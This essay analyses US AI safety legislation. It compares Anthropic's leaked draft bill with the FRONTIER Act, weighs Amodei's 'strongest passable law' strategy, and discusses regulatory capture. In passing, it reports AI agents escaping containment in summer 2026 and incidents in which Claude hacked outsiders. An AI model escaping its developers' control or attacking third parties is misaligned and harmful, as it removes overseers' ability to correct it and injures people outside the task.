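Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The act grew out of the June draft that House Democrats had rejected, and it replaces that draft's three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with a narrower override that has no expiry date. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three more sponsors from both parties and shows the bill as pending in committee. One of those sponsors, the Democrat Scott Peters, said in a statement from Obernolte's office that advice from researchers and civil society groups had improved the bill.

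The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place more duties on larger companies. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report when it released the model. A company that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would need a safety plan and a yearly audit of whether it followed the plan. Companies with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years would have to hire an evaluator to judge whether the plan was good enough.

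The Commerce Department would license these evaluators. It would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give evaluators a reason to be strict, since a lenient one could lose its whole business.

The act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. Anyone who deliberately broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

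| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Need a licence from the Commerce Department |
| Frequency of evaluations | Periodic | At least every six months, and whenever the department asks |
| Deadline for reporting an imminent danger | 72 hours after completing the assessment | 72 hours after identifying the danger |
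| Dangers that could justify a block | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | The same, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious crimes by an unsupervised model |
| Size of the danger | Over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | The same |
| Who orders a block | A federal judge | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Role of the courts | Decide every question afresh before any block | Review a final order afterwards, and overturn it only if it is unreasonable or unlawful |
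| Length of a block | Up to the judge | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State laws | Overrides laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and prevents states from suspending models | Overrides laws on the same three subjects |
| Updates to the rules | The department could not set standards for evaluators or for safe models | The department would set minimum requirements for safety plans and review them every year |

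The FRONTIER Act also has faults. It would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of most of this work but establishes the position in a single line of its definitions, which the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, spending and revenue, which could exempt some companies, but could not lower them to cover more. The Act is also unclear about which state laws it would override. It forbids states to impose "new" obligations, which could mean that existing ones survive, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

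Some complaints about Anthropic's draft also apply to the FRONTIER Act. Both would let developers choose their own evaluators, and both use the same figures for damage and casualties. The FRONTIER Act would also prevent other federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

### Where Anthropic's draft was stronger

Hashim, who wrote one of the harshest reviews of the draft, thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act in three areas: the security of AI companies, failures to contain a model, and the risks of automated AI research.

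An order blocking a model has little effect on a thief who has already copied its weights, so good security has to come first. Containment became urgent after AI agents escaped in the summer of 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a loss of control and to explain how they protect their weights, but it does not mention automated AI research. Its evaluators would have to consider the risks of models that a company uses internally, which would partly cover such research.

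The draft does not include automated research among the three dangers that could justify blocking a model, even though Amodei regards it as one of the greatest dangers. The Commerce Department could not block a model over such research until the research created an imminent risk of one of those three dangers.

### A model that raises the risk of an attack to 2%

The two texts could work very differently in the same case. Suppose Acme, the imaginary developer, is now one of the largest AI companies and has just released a model that is very good at biology. Acme's evaluator concludes that the model raises the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people from 0.1% to 2%.

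This is a large risk by the standards of other industries. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the yearly chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000, and most such accidents would kill far fewer people. But neither text would let the government block Acme's model unless the risk was also imminent.

In ordinary English, "imminent" means about to happen. Acme's lawyers would point out that a 2% yearly chance is about one in 2,600 each week, and that the attack would probably not occur even over ten years. A judge applying Anthropic's draft could easily agree with them. The evaluator might also decide the risk was not imminent, and then it would have no duty to alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

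The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a disaster. Under these definitions, a risk that exists now is imminent even if the attack itself is not close. Acme's model has posed such a risk since people could first use it, so the government would have the better argument. Acme could reply that this makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless, since nearly every risk from a released model is present in this sense. A court might sympathize, but Congress is free to define the word this way.

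The government would have to prove its case under both texts, but to very different standards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the evaluator's 2% was roughly right. No attack of this kind has happened, so the estimate would rest on laboratory tests and expert judgement, and Acme could hire experts who put the figure at 0.2%. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department would need only "adequate evidence" at a hearing it would hold itself. If Acme then went to court, the judge would ask whether the department had acted reasonably, and the department would probably win if it had relied on a licensed evaluator's careful estimate.

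Anthropic's draft would also require the judge to consider the cost of blocking the model. Suppose the model earns Acme $10 million a day, or about $3.7 billion a year, and adds about 190 expected deaths a year (1.9% of 10,000). American transport regulators value a life at roughly $13 million, which would put the cost of those deaths at about $2.5 billion a year. A judge comparing these figures might leave the model on the market.

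The FRONTIER Act requires a similar comparison at an earlier stage. Its evaluators would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so Acme's evaluator might make the same calculation and decide not to refer the matter to the government. But the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order without a referral and would not have to weigh the benefits.

The timing would differ too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would have up to three days to refer the case. The Secretary would then normally have to give Acme notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip this step only if the danger was too imminent to wait, which would be hard to claim about a risk of 2% a year. If the step took a week, the block would begin on about the tenth day. The first order would last up to 45 days. If the Secretary then made it final, it would last another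 90 days, so Acme's model could be unavailable until about day 145, or longer if the Secretary renewed the order.

Under Anthropic's draft, the model would normally stay available while the department prepared its case and the judge heard both sides. A judge who saw an emergency might act within days, but a dispute between experts over a 2% estimate could take months to resolve. A two-month delay would add about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of an attack, or about 32 expected deaths. A ten-day delay would add about five expected deaths.

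The FRONTIER Act would do more damage if the evaluator was wrong. Until the Secretary issued a final order, Acme could challenge the first one in court only by arguing that the law was unconstitutional. It could therefore lose up to 45 days of revenue, or $450 million, before any judge considered whether the model was dangerous.

### The dispute over blocking

The draft made Encode's Nathan Calvin "viscerally angry", and he criticised its instructions to the court. It required the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but did not mention the harm from leaving it available. A sensible judge would consider that second harm anyway, since the danger to the public would be the government's whole case. But lawyers can argue that Congress wanted the considerations listed in a statute to count for more than those it omitted.

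Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law. The draft would remove a state's ability to ask a court to order a company to stop endangering the public, although no state has won such an order against an AI developer.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics on X. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length and answers it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can when a workplace or a chemical poses an urgent danger. Anthropic also wanted to guard against abuse, because the power to halt a model is substantial. But Cimino accepted that the bar could not be "so high that the power never gets used when it's needed".

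Cimino added that the draft would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. This matters because the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic's own models off the market in June. His claim is hard to reconcile with TechSpot's account, in which no other department or agency could suspend a model. If Cimino is right, the draft would in one respect leave the government with more power than the FRONTIER Act, which would stop officials from using other laws to block a model because of an imminent catastrophe.

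Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with workplaces and chemicals because those dangers are limited, so it makes sense to weigh them against the benefits, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz also points out that workplace safety law is quicker than Cimino's comparison implies, since a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has heard about the case. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first, with a formal procedure for the developer to challenge the decision quickly in court.

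Anthropic's draft requires court approval before a model is blocked, while the FRONTIER Act can delay court review of a block for up to 45 days. Neither provides for an immediate order that lapses unless a judge confirms it within a week or two. Such an order would meet much of each side's concern, because it would stop Acme's model early and limit the damage if an official acted out of spite.

Anthropic has reason to worry about spite from the government. Besides the export controls, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on the military's use of Claude. Hashim thinks Anthropic clearly wrote the draft to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch". In an earlier post that Hashim quotes, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than the government's inability to enforce rules against everyone. The two motives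 are hard to separate, because a rule that protects Anthropic from unfair orders also protects careless rivals, even when an order against them is fair.

Mowshowitz's stronger objection is that the Commerce Department would need a case separate from the evaluator's findings, even though the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The judge would also owe those findings no deference. Cimino described Anthropic's aim as a petition "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment", which sounds easier to win than the petition the draft describes.

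### Evaluators, thresholds and state laws

Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected that without licences or standards, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many top-rated securities collapsed. Anthropic's June framework had suggested ways to prevent this kind of competition among evaluators.

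Cimino partly answered this criticism, writing that Anthropic would make it clearer that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. States could then set those standards, but a developer might face different ones in different states, which federal laws of this kind usually try to prevent.

Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the damage and casualty thresholds directly from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz answered that the thresholds were always a compromise with industry, and that the balance of power has since shifted towards people who want them lower.

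The draft also uses the borrowed numbers differently. In California, they define the disasters that a developer's safety plan must address, however far off those disasters may be. In Anthropic's draft, they help decide when the government may intervene, and it may do so only if the disaster is imminent. Huxiu observes that no publicly known AI accident has been large enough to meet the test. This is a weak objection on its own, because a block is meant to prevent such accidents, but it does mean that a judge would have no earlier case to use as a guide.

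Cimino conceded most on state law, calling the draft's wording "not precise enough" and promising to update it. He wrote that any override of state law should be narrow, and that the draft already preserved whistleblower laws, child protection and the right to sue under state liability law. He also wanted to make it clearer that states could regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. But he pointed out that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI bill that did not limit regulation at the state or federal level.

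Cimino also said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state AI safety law only with "a very strong federal standard". That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's June 2025 essay, which suggested that a national disclosure rule could replace the state ones. Mowshowitz doubts that the 2026 draft set such a standard either. Hashim thought the draft and the FRONTIER Act treated state law in mostly the same way. The main difference was what the public would get in return, since the FRONTIER Act would replace state audits with licensed evaluators and an emergency power the government could use quickly.

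Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, criticised the draft's rigidity. Purser argued that if Congress overrides many state safety laws, it should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Under the draft, only another act of Congress could have raised the standards. Hashim called this indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thought AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year.

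When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it asked for regulators to be able to update the rules, so it already supported Purser's request in principle. Cimino's general defence was that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. According to Hashim, Cimino suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

### Amodei's account of the draft

According to 凤凰网's translation, Amodei wrote in his December post on X that several congressional offices had asked Anthropic to turn its June framework into legislative language. He told his team to go ahead because he wanted to show that the company was serious about the framework and not just posturing.

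He now thinks Anthropic was wrong to package the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and that the override of state laws was too broad. He accepts responsibility for both mistakes. He also admitted that he had not read the draft. He said that if it had been a major effort to pass a law, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington discussing it with legislators. He had not meant it even as a starting point for negotiations over an AI safety law in 2027.

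This account is believable, and it fits with Amodei spending weeks on the details of SB 1047 but not reading this draft. It fits less well with the Anthropic spokesperson's statement to Politico that Congress should act on these policies. Legislators who received the draft had little reason to think Anthropic considered it a minor exercise. If one of them had introduced it unchanged, its effect would have been the same whatever Amodei's reasons for not reading it.

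Amodei also wrote that Anthropic advocates the same policies in private that it publishes. The draft mostly follows the June framework, which allowed for a law requiring the government to go to court first. But the framework also suggested that an agency could act when an evaluator found a "significant" catastrophic risk, while the draft required an imminent one. Acme's model would almost certainly pose a significant risk, but a judge might well decide that the risk was not imminent.

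Amodei did not list the limits on blocking among the mistakes. He defended the general idea behind them by arguing that agencies answerable to courts can end up stricter than unconstrained ones. He gave this as an example of how a position that seems to serve Anthropic's interests could lead to better regulation.

The history of chemical regulation suggests that a demanding court can have the opposite effect. The US Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years building a case to ban most uses of asbestos, and a federal court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not justified it well enough. The agency did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under the same power until after Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The comparison is imperfect because the asbestos ban was a permanent rule, not an emergency order, but it shows that an agency may stop using a power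 that is too hard to defend.

Amodei's argument also gives little reason to prefer the draft to the FRONTIER Act. The act would require the Secretary of Commerce to give written reasons for a final order, defend the first order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and face court review afterwards, so it would not grant the arbitrary power Amodei warns about. The two texts differ on whether the model stays available during the dispute and how closely the judge examines the evidence, and his claim about rigorous agencies does not settle either question.

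Cimino had promised a revised text in October, but none had become public by early December. Amodei wrote that he was not sure Anthropic would draft legislative language again, and that an informal framework that different legislators could use in their own bills might work better.

Amodei's November principles would change the draft by letting the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even if the risk was not imminent, and by making federal law mainly a minimum that states could exceed. Amodei says Anthropic will support bills or propose amendments to them based on how well they fit these principles. By that standard, the company should also ask for changes to the FRONTIER Act, because it would prevent Illinois from enforcing the audit requirements that Anthropic helped pass.

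## The argument that the strongest passable law is the right one to back

Anthropic has a general answer to critics of its record on legislation, which is that it supports the strongest AI safety law that can pass. Dario Amodei defended this strategy at length in October and December 2026, after the draft bill leaked. His reasoning, which is spread over several posts and essays, comes to roughly this:

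1. A company that builds the most advanced AI has more influence over its rivals and over lawmakers than one that has fallen behind.
2. An AI safety bill will fail unless at least one large AI company besides Anthropic is willing to stay neutral.
3. Campaigning for a bill that every other large company opposes leads to a veto and helps the opponents of regulation to organise.
4. Anthropic therefore does more for safety by backing a moderate bill than by holding out for a strong one.

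### The race to the top

Amodei calls his theory of influence the "race to the top". In his November essay, he says this means showing that a responsible practice is possible and letting competition spread it, not rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular practice, and when they accept the job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that after a few of these conversations, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

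Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with a similar plan in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic's example was not the only cause, since the British government was also pressing companies for safety plans at the time. A clearer case came in September 2026, when Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that within hours Sam Altman called this a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same". *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

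Anthropic has had much less success changing its rivals' positions on legislation. Its attempt to soften the industry's opposition to SB 1047 won over no other large developer, and The Information reports that Anthropic is at odds with other big technology firms over the Massachusetts bill. This difference is unsurprising, since a company can drop a voluntary practice, but not a law, when it becomes inconvenient.

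The record with politicians is mixed. Two days after Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace, President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy", and Grech notes that neither Altman nor Musk defended it in the days that followed. LawAI reports that Jay Obernolte tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Lori Trahan finally agreed, and wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had been a motive. Only a company at the frontier could have produced that evidence, and it had to build a model with dangerous abilities to do so.

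### How anyone could know that a bill cannot pass

Amodei applies the neutrality test to both California bills. In his December post, which 凤凰网 translated, he writes that Anthropic prepared a stronger draft of SB 53 that fed into the bill. He says Scott Wiener then had to compromise so that at least one large company other than Anthropic would support the bill or stay neutral.

The outcomes so far fit this rule. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed, and Illinois enacted one that OpenAI supported. But a company that expects a bill to pass has good reason to stop fighting it and ask for changes instead, so its neutrality may result from the bill's good prospects rather than cause them. Leicht, the policy writer, suspects that SB 53 would have succeeded without Anthropic's help.

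Massachusetts offers a better test. If the evaluation requirement becomes law over the opposition of OpenAI and Google, the rule is wrong, or at least out of date now that Anthropic is itself a very large company. If the bill fails, its defeat will be poor evidence that it was too ambitious, because most proposals fail. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues on which lobbyists were working in Washington. After four years, policy had not changed at all on about six in ten of them.

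Evidence from before a vote would be more useful, such as a count of committed legislators, a private warning from the governor, or a dated forecast. Amodei may well be right about SB 1047's chances, but he published Anthropic's forecast two years after the veto. If Anthropic wrote down its forecasts for each bill and released them later, outsiders could judge how well it predicts which laws can pass.

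Anthropic can also make its own forecast about a bill come true. Leicht describes officials reasoning in private that a policy can't be too toxic if Anthropic accepts it. They can also treat a lack of support from Anthropic as a sign that a policy is too toxic, so if the company withholds support because a bill looks hopeless, the bill becomes even less likely to pass.

Whether a bill can pass is a matter of probability. Suppose a strong bill would do 100 units of good and has a 15% chance of becoming law, while a moderate one would do 30 units and has a 60% chance. The strong bill would do 15 units of good on average and the moderate one 18, so Anthropic should back the moderate one. If the strong bill's chance is really 20%, its average rises to 20 units, and Anthropic should back it instead. Nobody can forecast a governor's decision accurately enough to tell 15% from 20%. A full calculation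 would also have to include how each choice affects later laws, which is even harder to predict.

The odds of passing a strong law also change with events. Hashim argues that the AI incidents of summer 2026 had made strong federal law much more achievable by October. Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, before most of that change, yet Anthropic was still circulating a draft under which blocking a dangerous model would have been harder than under the act. This is the hardest case for Anthropic to defend, because a stronger bill with sponsors from both parties was already before Congress. Anthropic could answer that the FRONTIER Act was still in committee and might never pass, but Amodei instead said that he had never meant the draft as a serious attempt to pass a law.

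### Whether strong demands create strong opposition

Amodei also makes a general criticism of safety advocates in his December post. 凤凰网's translation does not name the person he was answering. He thanks this person and their colleagues for working towards strong guardrails and disputes the main point of an article they had written, so he was probably addressing someone at an advocacy group.

Amodei thinks advocates often misjudge how much support a bill has, because the mood on social media can differ greatly from the state of negotiations. In 2024, he writes, Anthropic was attacked from both sides. One investor tried to get the company to oppose SB 1047 completely by making extreme threats, which Amodei compares to the Mafia's. The attacks from the safety community surprised him more, and he believes many of these critics did not understand the bill's political position. He also blames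 their partisan campaign for strengthening the coalition against AI regulation.

The bill's supporters mostly blamed investors close to Newsom instead. If they are right, gentler posts on social media would not have made much difference.

Amodei's story about the investor supports the advocates here. The investor wanted Anthropic to oppose the bill outright while Anthropic was trying to narrow it, so the offer of a narrower bill evidently did not satisfy everyone. Amodei also writes that parts of the government have been hostile to Anthropic partly because it campaigned for state laws in 2025 and 2026. Those laws were much milder than SB 1047, so moderate campaigns seem to provoke hostility too.

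Illinois is a better example for Amodei. Its audit bill had weaker requirements than SB 1047, OpenAI supported it, and the House passed it unanimously. But by then the public was more worried about AI, and other states had already passed similar laws. We can't separate the effect of the advocates' tactics from other causes, because no two similar states have considered AI bills at the same time, one with a moderate campaign and the other with an uncompromising one.

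### Whether an early compromise limits the result

A company that asks for a moderate law may get a weaker one. Mowshowitz argues that when a company circulates a bill, lawmakers see it as the company's request and can use it as a template or an anchor, an early offer that pulls the final agreement towards it. By this reasoning, Anthropic's draft could have done harm even if nobody ever introduced it.

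Anthropic's 2024 amendments show how this could work. Amodei described the final SB 1047 as halfway between the original bill and the version Anthropic suggested. Suppose the original had a strength of 100, Anthropic's version 40, and the final bill 70. If Anthropic had asked for 60 and the legislature had again settled halfway, the final bill would have had a strength of 80. A company that expects legislators to meet it halfway should ask for more than it is willing to accept. Amodei might reply that he wanted the version most likely to become law, and that a bill of strength 80 would have been even less likely to be signed.

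However, lawmakers have gone further than Anthropic asked. SB 53 required companies to report serious incidents, which Anthropic's 2025 framework did not. The FRONTIER Act would let an official suspend a model immediately, while Anthropic's framework from the month before had left open whether the government would first need a court's approval. In both cases, legislators also listened to other people who were asking for more.

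Laws that have already passed seem to anchor later bills more strongly than proposals do. New York cut its RAISE Act back until it mostly matched California's SB 53. But SB 53 may also have helped stronger bills. Amodei thinks this was its overall effect, and writes that its passage made it possible to promote such bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

### Whether firm advocates help the moderates

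Even if strong demands rarely succeed, they might make moderate ones look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. Radicals can also discredit the whole movement, which is called a negative radical flank effect.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They studied 2,772 people across two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Every participant read about the same moderate group, but the movement's other group varied. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. A radical agenda did not have this effect when the tactics were ordinary.

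Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway around London for several days. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have increased their support. The study had no comparison group that had missed the news, so something else might explain part of the increase.

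These results give only limited support to the idea that firm AI safety advocates help Anthropic. The effect in the experiments depended on a group's tactics rather than its aims. Groups that want licensing or a ban on superintelligence have radical aims, but they mostly use ordinary tactics, such as lobbying, advertising and open letters. The participants were also members of the public, and a legislator choosing between two bills may react differently. Neither study measured whether a legislature passed anything.

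Still, Anthropic is in the middle of the debate only as long as others ask for stricter laws. If every advocacy group adopted the company's proposals, Anthropic would be at the far end, and its approval would no longer reassure anyone that a bill was moderate. Amodei therefore has some reason to want firm advocates around, even if he thinks they chose the wrong bill in 2024.

### The exchange between Calvin and Amodei

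The October exchange was about Anthropic's conduct as a whole. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of Encode, wrote on 19 October 2026 that Anthropic's response to criticism of its draft bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei answered in a long post on X two days later. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) sets out Calvin's nine criticisms and summarises the replies.

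| Calvin's criticism | Does it concern regulation? | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4. Anthropic has its own chip team, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, has Claude leading 26% of its AI development tasks, and spends heavily on speeding up AI research | No | This is ordinary business, and it began before he called for a slower pace |
| 5. It dropped its promise to slow down or stop alone if it could not show that its models were safe | Not directly, since the promise was voluntary | The company needs flexibility |
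| 6. It wrote a separate, weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on internal use of its models | Yes | The company needs flexibility |
| 7. It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as a configuration mistake, and later retreated from this | Yes, since legislators relied on it for information | Anthropic could have handled this better |
| 8. After a White House accord on superintelligence, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | Only indirectly | Anthropic could have handled this better |
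| 9. It gave Congress a draft bill that would override state laws and make it very hard to block a model | Yes | Anthropic could have handled this better |

Amodei took responsibility for the last three but suggested a company that never made such mistakes would probably be too cautious. He also said something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day.

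He then listed nine things Anthropic had done over the past year that he said cost it money and made AI safer. Three concern regulation: its support for SB 53 and other state laws, his June essay calling for mandatory testing, and its support for chip export controls. Four concern its products and customers. Anthropic put strict biological safeguards on its models, held back Mythos, refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, and published long reports on its models and their risks. The other two are its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude and the gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

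Amodei believes his list far outweighs Calvin's, but the two lists mostly bear on different questions. Amodei's list clearly shows that Anthropic has at times given up money for safety. Calvin was asking whether the company's behaviour fits its warnings about the speed of AI progress. A company could delay one model for four months and still spend enormous sums to speed up the next ones.

On regulation, most of what Amodei lists is public advocacy, while Calvin's most serious complaints are about what Anthropic told Congress.

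### When a costly action is evidence of motive

A costly action is evidence of good motives only if a company with worse motives would have been less likely to take it. Suppose an observer thinks Anthropic is equally likely to care mainly about safety or mainly about profit. If a safety-minded company would take some action eight times out of ten and a profit-minded one only once in ten, seeing the action should raise the observer's confidence in the safety motive from 50% to 89%. If the profit-minded company would take it six times out of ten, because it also helps the business, that confidence should rise only to 57%.

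By this standard, the dispute with the Pentagon is probably the strongest item on Amodei's list. Anthropic lost government business and made a powerful enemy, and most companies would have given in. The delay of Mythos is also good evidence. Anthropic had models of this class in February but held back general release until June, when better safeguards against hacking were ready. Amodei estimates that the delay used up much of a several-month lead. But a company that cared only about profit might also have waited if it feared lawsuits or a government ban after a wave of cyberattacks.

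The items on regulation are harder to interpret. SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic already did, so the sacrifice in supporting it was largely political. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The June essay proposed a power to block models, which could hurt Anthropic badly, but publishing an essay takes little sacrifice. Campaigning in Massachusetts for evaluations that the company would have to undergo is better evidence than any of these.

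Amodei conceded that a critic could find a hidden motive behind each decision. Mowshowitz thinks legitimate considerations other than safety forced Anthropic into several of the decisions, but does not see a nefarious scheme in any of them.

This defence is also in tension with the race to the top. Amodei says responsible practices attract the best recruits and some customers. If so, they are partly good business, and the better the race to the top works, the less those practices can reveal about Anthropic's motives.

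Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies or products to promote. This is a good reason to think that Amodei believes what he says about the danger. It isn't evidence that he judges bills well, because a sincere person can still misread a legislature.

Amodei asks advocates not to attribute every disagreement to corporate interest. He says some disagreements come from different political calculations, and others from Anthropic's experience of training and releasing models, which helps it see where a rule might create perverse incentives. Anthropic probably does know things about this that advocates don't. Advocates could trust that knowledge more easily if the company explained a clause's expected effects when proposing it, so that other experts could check them.

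### Leicht's objection

Leicht accepts that Anthropic is sincere but thinks its roles undermine one another. In late 2025 he described four: developing frontier AI, supplying authoritative information about what AI can do, campaigning for particular laws, and keeping more distance from the Trump administration than its competitors do.

Leicht worries most about the conflict between informing the public and campaigning. Many safety advocates hope that a small accident or a near miss will alert politicians before a catastrophe. Somebody has to recognise the near miss, trace it to AI and explain what could have happened, and a frontier company is often in the best position to do this. But if the same company wants a law passed, its opponents will suspect that it chose its most frightening findings to win support. They will then discount what it publishes, which gives the company a reason to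 publish something even more alarming to compensate. Leicht thinks this harms Anthropic's credibility even if Anthropic never exaggerates.

The campaigning role also conflicts with the others. Anthropic's support for a bill has less influence the further the company moves from the rest of the industry. Its distance from the administration reduces that influence further, since sceptics can dismiss its proposals as partisan.

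These points cast doubt on the idea that a leading position brings political influence. Leicht advised campaigning less, not getting too far ahead of other companies in political funding, and concentrating on reliable information, which few others can provide. Anthropic did the opposite and gave $40 million to Public First Action in 2026.

Some of what followed fits Leicht's warning. He had expected the politics to get uglier once opponents could portray Anthropic as bankrolling the safety movement, and by October Trump's allies were campaigning against the company and its EA-linked allies. But Anthropic's information has not lost all its influence, since its findings about Mythos helped persuade Trahan months after the first of those gifts. Trahan is a Democrat, though, and Leicht was mainly worried about people who already distrusted the company.

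Democrats are about to control Congress, so Anthropic may have a more receptive audience than Leicht expected. Amodei wrote in December that he would be personally involved in legislation over the coming months, both in the states and in Washington.

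## What the charge of capture means

Amodei asks his critics not to blame every disagreement on corporate interest, but many of them do, usually calling it "capture". Opponents of regulation say Anthropic is trying to capture the government. Critics of effective altruism say a network of EA-funded advisers has already captured policymakers, and some safety advocates say the AI companies have captured the safety movement. Each accusation requires different evidence to support it, and two of them imply opposite behaviour from Anthropic.

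### Stigler's theory of regulation

The classic source is *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 paper by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The paper never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter about it, but most later writers on capture start from it.

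Stigler argued that a powerful industry may want rules from the government rather than money because a subsidy would attract new companies seeking a share, while a rule that keeps newcomers out protects the companies already there. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

He also studied the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Limits tended to be tighter where the railways' average haul was short, which is where trucks competed best. They were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were better. Heavy trucks damage poor roads, which could explain the last result, so even Stigler's example mixes private interests with public ones.

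A rule can also protect the public while hurting small companies. The economist Sam Peltzman makes this point about drug testing and the bank reforms after the 2008 crisis, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large companies could afford the paperwork more easily, and many small banks closed.

### What a claim of capture has to prove

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people diagnose capture far too easily. In their definition, capture happens when an industry intentionally and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

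- say what the public interest is, in a way that others could dispute
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused it

Showing that a group had a motive to influence a policy, or benefited from it, is not enough to prove capture, since every policy benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss compare the usual evidence to a quarrel between a father and son shortly before the father's murder. The quarrel would make the son a suspect but would not be enough to convict him.

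They also separate two forms of capture. Stigler's form gives an industry rules that keep competitors out. In "corrosive" capture, companies get weaker rules or weaker enforcement. One method is preemption, as when federal banking agencies, from the 1990s, stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks. By this account, the companies that want Congress to override state AI laws could be guilty of capture too, if the result harmed the public and they intended it.

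Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. Evidence that Anthropic influenced a law is therefore not enough to show that the law should be repealed or replaced.

### A study of capture by AI companies

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), use the word much more broadly. They list 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to funding research, exaggerating what AI can do and "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety but does little to protect it. They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion of existing laws, such as privacy and copyright laws.

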